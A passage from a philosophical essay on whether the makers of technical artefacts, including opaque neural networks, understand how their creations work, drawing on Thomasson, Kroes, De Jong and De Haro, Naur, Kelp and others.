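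Thomasson does not conclude that designers, as makers, can't be massively wrong about their systems. That conclusion would support anyone who thinks designer opacity impossible, but her treatment of a science-fiction example suggests that it would not follow. The philosopher James Nelson asks us to suppose that pencils are devices with which aliens monitor us, and that the aliens have fooled us into thinking that we make them for writing. Thomasson answers that the aliens would then be the makers and would know what they had made, while the people in the pencil factory would only believe that they were makers. So nobody can be certain of being a maker, even though makers know what they make.

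Epstein (2012), in *Review of Creations of the Mind, ed. Margolis and Laurence*, remarks that Thomasson sets "a much higher bar" for being a genuine maker than most of the book's other contributors do. This is partly why her guarantee is so secure, since people who are badly wrong about a thing don't count as its makers. It also makes the guarantee less useful against designer opacity. If the bank's staff turned out to be massively wrong about their network, Thomasson's argument would imply that they had not made the kind of thing they thought they had, but it wouldn't give them the understanding they lacked.

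### Inventors who were wrong about their inventions

Several philosophers think the argument fails even for genuine makers. Hilary Kornblith, whom Koslicki quotes, denies that the maker's intention settles what a thing is. Suppose that whoever made the first carabiner, the metal clip climbers use to attach ropes, had a purpose in mind that no user ever shared, such as emergency brass knuckles (Koslicki's example). Kornblith thinks carabiners would still be what their users take them to be. The maker couldn't insist, "I know what these things are; after all, I made them", because the word "carabiner" belongs to a public language.

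Koslicki's own example is the telephone. Suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant it as an aid for people with impaired hearing, and that later users turned it into a means of talking over long distances. Bell would then have invented the telephone while being wrong about what telephones are. The history is doubtful, since Bell's patent of 1876 was for an improvement in telegraphy, but the argument needs only the possibility. Koslicki considers four replies on Thomasson's behalf:

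- *Describe Bell's intention more generally.* Bell meant to make a device that turns sound into electrical signals, and left its use open. Koslicki objects that this misdescribes someone who, by hypothesis, had a specific use in mind.
- *Add the users' purpose to Bell's.* The telephone then has two functions. But this puts modern hearing aids and telephones in the same kind, with the hearing aids closer to the original idea.
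- *Let either makers or users decide.* This gives no answer when they disagree, and the example is about a disagreement.
- *Count the users as makers of something new.* Bell made one kind of device, and the users made another out of it.

Koslicki takes the idea of users as makers most seriously. Simon Evnine has developed it by comparing such cases to the reclaiming of a slur. A community deliberately uses an old word against its established use, and once the practice catches on, there is in effect a new word with the same spelling. This reply protects the maker's knowledge, since Bell and the users each knew what they had made, though it may seem odd that people could create a new kind of device without altering any wiring.

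Makers and users can agree about an object and all be mistaken, as with amulets. Someone makes the first amulet to ward off evil spirits, and people copy and wear amulets for centuries for the same purpose, but there are no evil spirits. Koslicki suggests that amulets may really be a kind of jewellery, whatever everybody thinks. Evnine answers that a new kind can exist because the maker's society widely accepts that the objects work, but this rules out the possibility that the whole society has misclassified them. Koslicki also mentions ancient clay pots that archaeologists found in Iraq in 1936, which seem able to work as batteries. She leaves open whether they are batteries, but if they are, probably nobody who made or used them knew it.

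Thomasson could reply that nobody has ever made a thing that wards off spirits, so by her test of fit there are no amulets in that sense. Or she could say that the concept of an amulet consists mainly of its form and how people are to wear it, which the makers got right. On either reply, the makers knew what they were trying to achieve but were wrong about whether and how the object achieved it.

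In *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege*, Verdejo (2014) disputes a different step in the argument. He agrees that a maker needs a concept of the thing, but denies that having a concept involves knowing what defines it. He relies on anti-individualism, the view that which concepts you have depends partly on your surroundings, including the people around you. Its best-known defender, Tyler Burge, imagines a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the belief is false, but it is still about arthritis because the patient shares the word with doctors who know what it means.

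In Verdejo's story, Caroline lives in a community that has never had sofas. She thinks of one, builds it, leaves a note on it saying it is for sitting, and dies. In one version, her neighbours read the note and sit down. In the other, they decide it is a work of art or a religious object, put it in a museum and copy it, and many of the copies would collapse under a person's weight. Verdejo calls these objects "safos". He concludes that in the second version Caroline made the first safo, had the concept of a safo, and was wrong about what safos are for.

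The obvious reply is that Caroline made a sofa and her neighbours misunderstood it, since an inventor stipulates what the invention is. Verdejo answers that anyone, maker or not, can reject the community's authority over a word, so stipulation gives makers no special knowledge. He adds that if stipulation alone settled what an artefact is, artefacts would be purely private. He also observes that by 2014 Thomasson herself was giving public norms a larger role in her account.

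The story is troubling because it makes the contents of Caroline's mind depend on what happened after her death. Verdejo accepts this as a natural consequence of communities having histories, but others may take it as a reason to doubt the theory, or at least to doubt that it covers inventors. *Pencils Have a Point*, for example, argues against applying this kind of view, also called externalism, to words for artefacts in general. Verdejo claims only that Thomasson is wrong if anti-individualism is true, and he makes that claim plausible.

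The dispute is about what Caroline's object is and what it is for. Verdejo allows that she may know a good deal about its shape, structure and materials. Even if she was wrong to think it was a seat, she would have been the person for the museum's carpenter to ask if it sagged.

### What it is for and how it works

Even if Thomasson can answer all these objections, her guarantee covers only what is in the maker's concept of the kind, and she puts few limits on what that has to be. The defining features may be functional, structural, aesthetic, historical or a mixture. In her example, the maker of a toaster intends to create something that toasts bread, and may also want it to have curved sides, which have nothing to do with its being a toaster. If toasting bread is all that defines a toaster, the guarantee is only that the maker can't be massively wrong about toasters being for toasting bread.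 The maker may still have no idea why the wire glows or why the bread turns brown.

Knowing an artefact's success criteria is therefore different from knowing its mechanism, the parts and interactions that produce its behaviour. A person can know either without the other. For example, an archaeologist might work out how every gear in an ancient device turns without knowing what the device was for.

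The guarantee covers more when the definition of a kind includes some structure. A tailor can't make double-breasted waistcoats while being massively wrong about how the front fastens. An engineer who sets out to build a four-cylinder petrol engine has to know that it burns petrol inside four cylinders, which is part of the mechanism. But how the flame spreads through each cylinder isn't part of the definition, and for a long time engineers could build such engines without knowing much about it.

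Thomasson's own account of who counts as a maker supports the same conclusion. Since machines now do much of the physical work, she counts everyone responsible for production, including the designers of the machinery and even customers who order goods to a fairly specific description. A hospital that orders a silent pump to deliver 40 millilitres an hour, within 2%, may on this account be one of the pump's makers. The hospital has the success criteria exactly right, but it may employ nobody who knows how a pump works. If the guarantee of knowledge holds for every maker, it can't include knowledge of the mechanism.

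She also says that many properties of artefacts, such as weight, flammability and chemical make-up, may not depend on anyone's beliefs about them. Makers can also be ignorant about an individual object. The potter knows what cups are, but may not know that this one has a gap until the tea leaks out.

A designer can know the criteria for an artefact without knowing whether it meets them. According to Koslicki, Thomasson accepts that inventors may not know whether they have carried out their intentions. This matters most when a criterion refers to the mechanism. If the bank requires that its network not use postcodes as a substitute for ethnic origin, the model builder knows exactly what the bank wants. But whether the network meets that requirement depends on its weights, and the builder doesn't learn about those by writing the requirement.

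A defender of maker's knowledge could add the premise that nobody really makes a thing without a concept of how it works. A network would then not be its builders' artefact, and designer opacity would be impossible. But the premise implies that the people who baked leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive did not really make it, and they surely did. It would also make it true by definition that makers understand their artefacts. People who train networks would no longer count as makers, but one could still ask how much they understand. Thomasson's argument does not depend on any account of what it takes to understand a mechanism, which is a separate matter.

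### Beverley's complaint

Robert Mackenzie Beverley used the idea that good machines require knowledgeable makers to argue against Charles Darwin. His book *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, published anonymously in 1867 but often dated to 1868, objected that, if Darwin was right, someone could produce even a flawless and elegant machine without knowing how to make it. Beverley thought this so absurd that he printed it in capitals. He wrote that Darwin seemed to think "Absolute Ignorance fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom" as creator.

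The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who has quoted the passage with delight for years, holds that Beverley described Darwin's idea accurately and was wrong only to find it ridiculous (Dennett 2009). Natural selection produces eyes and wings because organisms vary and the better-equipped ones leave more offspring, and nobody has to understand optics or flight. Dennett sees the same inversion in the work of Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett concludes that competence doesn't have to come from comprehension.

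This doesn't refute Thomasson. Nobody intended to make an eye or set criteria for its success, so on her account an eye isn't an artefact and has no maker whose knowledge could be in question. Darwin refuted the assumption that somebody must have understood an intricate working mechanism before it existed. An engineer could likewise set the success criteria and let variation and selection produce the mechanism, as some engineers have done with electronic circuits. Such an engineer knows how to make the machine, in Beverley's phrase, and can run the process again to make another, but may not know how either one works.

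## What it is to understand a technical artefact

Philosophers disagree about what is missing when an engineer can make a machine but doesn't know how it works, partly because some of them count the ability to make the machine as a way of understanding it.

### Structure, function and the link between them

According to Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, a technical artefact is both a physical object that obeys the laws of nature and a means to an end, which it can be only because people have ends. People describe these two sides in different terms. A structural description of a television set lists its materials, shapes and currents without mentioning that anyone watches it. In a functional description, the set is something that produces moving pictures, and its contents are left unspecified.

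Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, argue that nobody can describe an artefact fully in terms of only its physical properties or only people's intentions. Engineers say that a screwdriver works well or badly, and a purely physical description can't include such judgements. But intentions aren't enough either, since a rubber screwdriver won't turn a screw, whatever its maker intended. Kroes and Meijers find computer programs a less clear case, because programs share some features with screwdrivers and others with social objects such as codes of law.

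A designer has to connect the description of an artefact's function with the description of its structure. The work typically starts with a required function and ends with a blueprint. Kroes holds that an adequate design also contains, at least implicitly, a *technological explanation*, which shows how the structure in the blueprint will perform the function. So a designer can have complete descriptions of both function and structure and still lack this explanation, as the builder of the bank's lending model does.

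Kroes's example of a technological explanation is the Newcomen engine, which pumped water out of mines from about 1712. It works in a cycle:

1. A fire turns water in a boiler into steam, which takes up far more room than the water did.
2. A valve opens, steam fills a cylinder, and the piston in the cylinder rises.
3. The valve closes and cold water sprays in. The steam condenses and leaves a partial vacuum.
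4. The atmosphere pushes the piston down into the vacuum. A great beam connects the piston to the pump rods, so the rods go up and raise water.

Mårten Triewald, who described the engine in 1734, knew all these steps, but he thought that steam was "nothing but moist air" and that the cold water made this air shrink. Kroes still credits the engineers of the time with a detailed understanding of how fire drove the pumps, which seems fair, because they were right about every step. But Triewald's mistake would have mattered for some purposes, such as calculating the engine's power. Air that cools from the boiling point of water to room temperature shrinks by only about a fifth, whereas condensing steam shrinks to less than a thousandth of its volume. An engineer who relied on the moist-air theory would therefore have greatly underestimated the engine's power.

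The explanation also has a logical gap, because the four steps explain why the pump rods move but not why moving them is the engine's *function*. If someone connected the beam to a flywheel, the engine could drive spinning machines instead, and all the steps up to the movement of the piston would stay the same. Similarly, the moon's motion causes the tides, but nobody thinks that causing them is the moon's function. Engineers can't deduce the structure from the function either, since many different structures could drive the same pumps.

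Kroes suggests that engineers cross the gap by turning a causal claim into a rule of action:

- *Causal claim:* putting the engine into operation makes the pump rods move up and down.
- *Rule of action:* to make the pump rods move up and down, put the engine into operation.

The rule is reliable as long as the causal claim is well established and nothing interferes, though it doesn't follow logically from that claim. It also presents the engine as a means to an end. According to Zhu's *A Call for Technological Understanding* (2025), the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder objected that structure explains only an artefact's behaviour, and that a separate theory is needed to determine when a behaviour counts as a function. Designers can usually leave this dispute to philosophers, because they chose the function or a client gave it to them. But they may not know how the structure causes the behaviour.

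### Operational principles

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that physics leaves out the most important thing about a machine, its operational principle, which is the way its parts combine to achieve its purpose. In a passage that Kroes quotes, he says that a full physical description of a machine "tells us nothing about it as a machine". Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, applied the idea to aircraft. In 1809, when many inventors still hoped to fly by flapping wings, George Cayley proposed driving a rigid surface forward so that the resistance of the air would hold it up. The laws of physics permit such a machine, but nobody could have derived Cayley's proposal from them.

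"Nothing" is too strong, because archaeologists often work out a stone tool's purpose from its shape, as Kroes says, and even Polanyi allowed that physical details can be a clue. But Polanyi and Vincenti were right that a designer needs an idea that physics doesn't supply.

However, someone who knows only an artefact's operational principle knows fairly little about it. Cayley's principle doesn't specify how much weight a particular wing will carry, or explain why one wing carries more than another. If understanding an artefact meant only knowing its operational principle, almost all designers would understand what they had designed.

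### Understanding as the ability to achieve an aim

*Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro 2025; final version in *Synthese*, 2026) offers a more demanding account, modelled on the work of Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science who treats understanding as a skill. On de Regt's view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it without exact calculations. For instance, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see at once that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder.

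Intelligibility in this sense depends on the scientists as well as the theory, because a theory may suit the skills and background of one group and be useless to another. De Regt also presents the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible.

De Jong and De Haro replace the theory with an artefact and the phenomenon with a practical aim. They write an artefact as t = ⟨X, P, a⟩, where X is a physical structure, P is the phenomenon that X produces, and a is the direct aim that P achieves. The direct aim serves an ultimate aim, A, which is not part of the artefact. Their two examples are magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which makes pictures of the inside of the body, and a quantum computer that uses superconducting circuits.

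| | MRI scanner | Superconducting quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Structure X** | Main magnet, coils that even out the field, a system that locates the region of tissue | Circuits that hold the quantum bits (qubits), electronics that control them with microwave pulses, refrigeration |
| **Phenomenon P** | The magnet aligns protons in the tissue; their signal leads to a digital image | Qubits enter combinations of two states and become correlated with each other |
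| **Direct aim a** | Images that meet set specifications and that a doctor can interpret | Running quantum algorithms reliably |
| **Ultimate aim A** | Examining the body without cutting it open | Solving problems that ordinary computers can't solve in practice |

The direct aim often only approximates the ultimate one. A scanner can produce an excellent image that doesn't help with the diagnosis, and doctors looked for disease in other ways before scanners existed.

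The account consists of three criteria, which in slightly simplified form are:

- *Technological understanding:* people understand an aim A technologically if they can realise it by using an artefact t.
- *Intelligible artefacts:* an artefact t is intelligible to a person S in a context C if S can recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of operating t without actually operating it.
- *Technological understanding in design:* people understand A if they can realise it by designing t, that is, by constructing a structure X that produces a phenomenon P and so achieves a direct aim a that embodies A.

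For De Jong and De Haro, "using" an artefact includes operating an existing one for an existing aim, designing one for a given aim, and thinking up a new aim and artefact together. A scientist starts with a phenomenon and asks why it occurs, while a designer may choose the phenomenon and asks which structure will produce which phenomenon for the direct aim.

People have technological understanding in the MRI case because they can use scanners to examine patients. The scanner is also intelligible to a radiologist, who can predict how a change in the magnetic field or the radio pulses will alter the image. In the quantum case, de Jong and De Haro grant that physicists understand the phenomena well. But engineers have not found a structure that lets them read the qubits quickly and accurately enough while allowing the machine to be scaled up. De Jong and De Haro conclude that the engineers don't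 yet have full technological understanding of how to achieve the ultimate aim.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the criterion as De Jong and De Haro word it. The criterion says that people understand an aim *if* they can realise it, which doesn't imply that they fail to understand it if they can't. De Jong and De Haro must mean "if and only if", but that seems to deny understanding to designers whose machines nobody builds. Charles Babbage finished the drawings for his Difference Engine No. 2 in 1849. The Science Museum in London built its calculating section in 1991, and it worked. Babbage presumably understood how to mechanise the calculation long before then. The criterion may still hold if "can" includes what Babbage could have done with enough money and good enough machinists. But then the lack of a working quantum computer doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. The problems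 that its designers can't solve even on paper are better evidence.

### Does success prove understanding?

De Jong and De Haro also conclude that "successful artefactual design always demonstrates technological understanding". If they are right, a designer can hardly succeed without such understanding, and only failed or unfinished projects could show a lack of it.

For de Jong and De Haro, the object of technological understanding is, strictly speaking, the aim and not the artefact. A designer who achieves the aim therefore understands it by definition, but may still be ignorant of much about the artefact. De Jong and De Haro add, however, that successful design implies that the artefact is intelligible to its designer, who must be able to reason about how changes in the structure would change the phenomenon and so affect the aim. This further claim is not true by definition, and it could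 be false of some designers.

The smiths who hardened blades without knowing about crystals are a good test case for de Jong and De Haro's claim, because they achieved their aim. They would probably pass the general test for intelligible artefacts, which concerns the consequences of operating a thing. People can learn those without knowing what goes on inside, and an experienced smith could tell in advance that a blade would be hard but brittle if nobody reheated it after quenching. The designer's version of the test is harder to apply, because smiths knew how their treatment affected the blade but not what it changed inside. If that knowledge is enough, an artefact can be intelligible to a designer who treats it as a black box. Otherwise, the smiths succeeded without finding their blades intelligible, and the claim is false.

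De Jong and De Haro might answer that a designer must have "sufficient knowledge" of how the phenomenon comes about to produce and control it. But if that means sufficient for success, the designer may need to know very little. They could also deny that working by trial and error is designing, but that would make their claim true by narrowing the meaning of "design". Circuits that engineers obtain by artificial evolution are a harder test of the claim.

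### Propellers without an adequate theory

Trial and error can be far more systematic than the smiths' methods were. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Vincenti describes propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926. Engineers already knew the operational principle, which is that a propeller blade is a twisted wing that drives air backwards as it turns. They also had theories, including one that treated each slice of the blade as a small wing and added up the forces. But their predictions weren't accurate enough for a designer to choose between similar blades.

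Durand and Lesley therefore varied the shape and measured what happened. Their first series had 48 model propellers, which differed in the outline and cross-section of the blades and in pitch, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it were screwing its way through something solid. They ran each model in a wind tunnel and measured its efficiency:

efficiency = (thrust × airspeed) / power supplied

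They did this for different values of V/(nD), where V is the airspeed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Designers could use this ratio to apply the results to full-size aircraft. For example, a 3-foot model making 20 turns per second in air moving at 40 feet per second has a ratio of 40/(20 × 3), or about 0.67. A 9-foot propeller of the same shape, turning equally fast on an aircraft flying at 120 feet per second, has the same ratio and therefore roughly the same efficiency. A designer who knew the engine and the intended speed could look up which pitch would work best. Vincenti argues that engineers use such tests to manage without a good enough theory.

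The designers who used these results clearly had some understanding of propellers. Kroes requires a well-established causal relation for a rule of action, and the tests established many, such as that a certain pitch gives the best efficiency at a certain speed. He also wants an explanation of how the structure produces the function, which the designers could give only in outline. They could explain why a propeller pulls an aircraft forward, but often not why one blade was slightly better than another. On de Jong and De Haro's account, the designers understood their aim because they achieved it. They could also foresee that a faster aircraft would need a coarser pitch, so propellers were at least roughly intelligible to them.

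De Regt regards the ability to answer what-if questions as one of the skills that make up understanding. The propeller data complicate this, because a designer could use a chart to answer many such questions, such as what would happen if the blades were narrower or the aircraft 10% faster. A newcomer with the chart could do as well as an expert, provided that someone had tested nearby cases. The difference between the two would appear outside the tested range. When the tips of the blades approach the speed of sound, for example, efficiency falls sharply, and a chart from slower tests would not show this. The chart therefore gave its users only part of what a theory would have given them.

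### Knowing how to build

Some philosophers would say that the propeller designers had a different kind of understanding, not just less of the usual kind. Kieval and Westerblad (2024), in *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, argue that *pragmatic understanding*, which is understanding how to do something, doesn't depend on having an explanation. People acquire it by working out design rules from what has worked before.

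Their example is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the folded shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Amino acids that are far apart in the sequence may touch in the folded protein, and when one of them mutates, the other tends to change as well. The designers therefore chose an architecture that is good at finding connections between distant items in a sequence. They also knew that distances in space obey the triangle inequality. For any three amino acids i, j and k,

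distance(i, k) ≤ distance(i, j) + distance(j, k)

So the designers arranged the network's calculations in triangles, to push its estimates towards distances that could all belong to one solid shape. Their reasons were good, and show that they were not just trying things at random. But these reasons explain only why they gave the network a certain form before training, and not what it computes afterwards.

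Kieval and Westerblad say that pragmatic understanding may be the best anyone can achieve with some opaque systems, and that it can also help people find explanations later. Their slogan is that scientists understand things pragmatically because they know how to build them, and they cite a 1994 paper by Fred Dretske, *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. But Dretske's title implies only that being able to build something is necessary for knowing how it works, not that it is sufficient. A cook who can make a soufflé may have no idea why it rises. The slogan is more plausible if it concerns only the process of building and not the resulting structure.

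Westerblad has since applied the idea to scientific instruments. In the abstract of *Instrumental understanding* (2026), on the philosophy website PhilPeople, he argues that an instrument's opacity may hinder some kinds of scientific understanding but is compatible with pragmatic understanding, and that an opaque instrument can even extend pragmatic understanding by allowing people to do more.

Success alone may not be enough for understanding. Stuart argues in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* that people have pragmatic understanding only if they have relevant skills and are responsible for having them. Unlike a mere ability, a skill is specific to a task, and people can learn it and partly control it. A designer who has learned to match propellers to engines would qualify, but someone who carved one excellent propeller by luck would not. De Jong and De Haro also discuss skill,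 but their criterion for designers covers only whether people can realise the aim.

### Knowledge that no text contains

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that programmers' main product is a theory, which is knowledge about the program that goes beyond its text. The program and its documentation are secondary. He takes the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, you must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration but also see that the theory applies to both pendulums and planets, and be able to recognise other cases like them.

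According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond the documentation:

1. *Relate the program to the world.* The programmer can say which activity or aspect of the world each part of the program corresponds to, and how the program handles any aspect that matters.
2. *Justify the program.* The programmer can explain why each part is as it is.
3. *Modify the program.* When someone wants the program to do something new, the programmer can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and can fit the change into the existing design.

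Naur's main evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a particular computer. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language on a different machine, and received the annotated program, long discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. These patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

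Group B finished its compiler with this help. Other programmers later took over the compiler without any guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

Naur also describes a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full-time for several years. They relied almost entirely on their knowledge of it and on the annotated program, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had full documentation but regularly ran into difficulties, which the experienced group cleared up easily.

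These cases show that good documentation can fail to convey a design to capable people, but not that all documentation must fail. Naur argues separately for the stronger claim. He says that to modify a program well, a programmer must recognise similarities between situations in the world, and that nobody can reduce these to rules, any more than people can state rules for recognising faces or tunes. He concludes that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". This conclusion is doubtful, because neural networks now recognise faces, and engineers can store everything such a network needs for the task in a file. An ability that nobody can put into rules therefore need not exist only in people's heads. But a file of weights doesn't teach its reader to recognise anyone, so Naur may still be right that programmers can't pass on their theory by writing it down.

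Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive if they work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn from a teacher. Naur calls reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", but he also warns that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. He probably means that a new team can't recover the old theory but can, with effort, build another that fits the text. He generally recommends discarding the program and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

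Naur thus allows that designers can succeed without understanding, whereas de Jong and De Haro do not. The programmers who altered the compiler for ten years decided how it was put together, so they were among its designers. If their changes did what they wanted, they achieved their aims without having the theory of the program, even though those changes gradually ruined the program. De Jong and De Haro concentrate on physical artefacts, but they expect their account can be adapted to software, where it would have to deal with such cases.

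Naur is almost as confident as the defenders of maker's knowledge that a program's original programmers understand it. He thinks that building a program is the same as building its theory, so a team can't finish one without the other. This is plausible when people think out each part of the program before they write it, but his view gives no reason to expect the team to have a theory of any part that an automated search produced.

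### Making sense of an artefact

Zhu uses "technological understanding" differently, to mean how people make sense of their interactions with artefacts. Someone sitting on the floor may use a chair as a table, and people can hang clothes on a treadmill's handles. How people understand an artefact depends on what it offers them (a handle offers a grip), on the context, and on their own skills and imagination. Zhu distinguishes this from technological explanation, which concerns what an artefact's structure enables it to do and can justify its design.

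On this view, an artefact is not yet fully understood when its design is finished. Designers may know less than users about what it is good for, as in the story that Bell meant the telephone as a hearing aid. They can usually remedy this by watching people use the artefact. But a person can make sense of a treadmill as a clothes rack without knowing that it has a motor. We can therefore learn little from Zhu's account about whether designers understand the mechanism, and Zhu offers the account mainly as a way of studying users.

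### What each account demands of a designer

The propeller designers are a useful case for comparison, because they succeeded and had good evidence but lacked an adequate theory.

| Account | What a designer must have | Did the propeller designers have it? | Can a designer succeed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroes | An explanation of how the structure performs the function | In outline | Yes, but the design would not be adequate by Kroes's standard |
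| Polanyi and Vincenti | The operational principle | Yes | Rarely |
| De Jong and De Haro | The ability to achieve the aim by design, and a qualitative grasp of how structure affects the result | The ability, yes; the grasp, partly | No |
| Kieval and Westerblad | Methods and design rules that tend to lead to success | Yes | Perhaps by luck |
| Naur | A reason for every part, and the ability to modify the design well | Mostly, for shapes similar to those tested | Yes, at least for a while |
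| Zhu | A sense of what people can do with the artefact in a given context | Probably | Yes, since users may find purposes that the designer never thought of |

As with the bank's model, how much of this matters depends on the success criteria. A chart and the skill to use it may be enough for an efficient propeller on an ordinary aircraft, but not for a client who wants assurance about untested speeds. The same applies to the theory Naur demands, which would help someone modify a program. A team that will run its program once and then delete it doesn't need such a theory, but a bank that expects to use a program for thirty years does.

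## What makes understanding partial

It seems natural to say that the designers who relied on propeller charts understood propellers "partly" or "in outline". This assumes that understanding comes in degrees. Knowing a single fact doesn't seem to come in degrees, since you either know that Paris is the capital of France or you don't. If understanding worked the same way, anyone who didn't fully understand a system wouldn't understand it at all.

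### Degrees and thresholds

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, defines degrees of understanding by comparison with an ideal. Someone with the best possible understanding of a thing would know everything there is to know about it, and that knowledge would be as well connected as possible. Everyone else understands the thing to the degree that they come close to this ideal.

Kelp requires connected knowledge because people can know many facts without connecting them. He imagines someone who hears four facts about a piece of litmus paper, each from a different informant and in a different language: that a liquid turned the paper red, that only acids do this, that the liquid is an acid, and that this is why the paper changed colour. A listener who never connected the four facts would know them all but understand very little.

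Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, also thinks that understanding comes in degrees, but doubts that one ideal fits every context. On this account, the degree depends on how well a person can use a theory or model, how well it fits the facts, and how good the person's reasons are for accepting it. People may have to trade these off. A scientist forecasting a region's climate may want the most accurate model even if it is hard to use, while a teacher may prefer a cruder one that students can handle. So if one engineer has a more accurate picture of a machine and another has a more usable one, there may be no general answer to which of them understands it better.

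Other philosophers think there is a minimum below which a person doesn't understand at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle reserved the word *episteme*, which overlaps with our "understanding", for an exceptional achievement. If that were the minimum, engineers would hardly ever understand anything. Khalifa sets it much lower in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*. *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023) reports that Khalifa requires only that a person believe at least one approximately correct explanation of the thing.

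The idea that even partial understanding requires some minimum has some appeal. It would be odd to say that someone who knows only that a lift has red doors slightly understands how it works. Kelp replies that philosophers who begin with a minimum tend to set it too high, and takes an example from Peter Lipton. Galileo imagined tying a heavy weight to a light one. If heavier things fell faster, the light weight should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either weight alone, because it is heavier. Someone who follows this argument seems to understand why the speed of a fall doesn't depend on mass. Yet the argument shows only that the alternative is impossible, and Lipton doesn't count that as an explanation.

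Even on Kelp's scale, a person may gain no understanding from a detailed theory that happens to be true. Suppose someone invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants that lived on the sea floor. The inventor can elaborate the story and draw conclusions from it, and by luck it is true. Kelp says the inventor understands elephants no better than before, because inventing a story that turns out to be true does not give the inventor knowledge.

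Hubert and Malfatti point out that understanding can have both a scale and a threshold. The scale measures how much a person understands, and the threshold is the point at which we can say without qualification that they understand. Kelp and Khalifa both let the context set this threshold. For Kelp, you understand something in a given context if you know enough about it to do the task at hand, assuming you also had any other skills the task requires. (This condition allows for people such as a dyslexic student who understands the material but can't show it in the exam.) Khalifa, who can drive a car but not repair one, meets a driver's standard for understanding why the car moves, but not a mechanic's.

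Khalifa adds that no context can lower the threshold below the minimum, and the disagreement on this point remains. This disagreement makes little difference to engineers, because they nearly always know at least one correct explanation of something their system does.

Designers' success criteria set the task against which their understanding is judged. "The engineers understand their lift" may therefore be true while they are maintaining it in an office block and false when they have to adapt it for a hospital, even though they have forgotten nothing. Everyone's understanding of every machine is partial by the standard of Kelp's ideal, so the designers' own criteria are more useful.

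### Five ways to fall short

Two designers may both understand a system in part and yet lack quite different things. Take an invented lift controller, a small computer that chooses the next floor, works the doors, and starts and stops the motor. A designer's grasp of it could fall short in five ways:

- *Some parts only.* The designer can explain how the controller chooses the next floor but not how it brakes the motor.
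- *Some levels of description only.* The designer knows the rule (answer every call in the direction of travel before turning back) but not how the code carries it out, or can follow every line of the code but couldn't state the rule.
- *Some operating conditions only.* The designer knows what the lift does on an ordinary day, but not what it does if the power fails between floors and returns a second later.
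- *Roughly but not exactly.* The designer knows that a faster lift needs more distance to stop, but not how much more.
- *Spread over several people.* Each designer understands something that the others don't, and nobody understands all of it.

Sometimes a rough grasp is enough. A lift that travels at speed v and slows at a steady rate a stops within a distance

d = v² / (2a)

A lift moving at 2 metres per second, and slowing by 1 metre per second every second, needs 2 metres to stop. If the designer raises the speed by a quarter, to 2.5 metres per second, it needs about 3.1 metres, over 50% more. Someone who knew only that faster lifts need more distance to stop would see that the braking had to start earlier, but would have to guess where to put the sensor that starts it.

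A designer may also understand two levels of description but miss the connection between them. Hubert and Malfatti give the example of a falling cannonball. You can know how to explain its fall by Newton's law of gravitation and by the conservation of energy without realising that physicists can derive one explanation from the other. Similarly, a designer might know the lift's rule and be able to read its code, but not notice which lines make the lift finish its upward calls first.

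Engineers may understand how a system behaves under some operating conditions but not others. This kind of gap is probably the easiest to overlook, because ordinary use doesn't reveal it. Users of propeller charts had such a gap at blade speeds near the speed of sound.

### What a team understands

In every large engineering project, the knowledge is spread over several people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks how it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence yourself. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to think that A does, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary investigation. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B couldn't follow A's evidence. Hardwig, who struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, believes in relativity on this basis. But B's reasons are not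 evidence for the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on each other in this way must end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig's argument explains how the lift's programmer can be justified in believing that a colleague's brake will hold 1,000 kilograms, but this belief doesn't give the programmer the colleague's understanding of the brake. The programmer can rely on the figure but may have no idea what would happen if the brake got wet.

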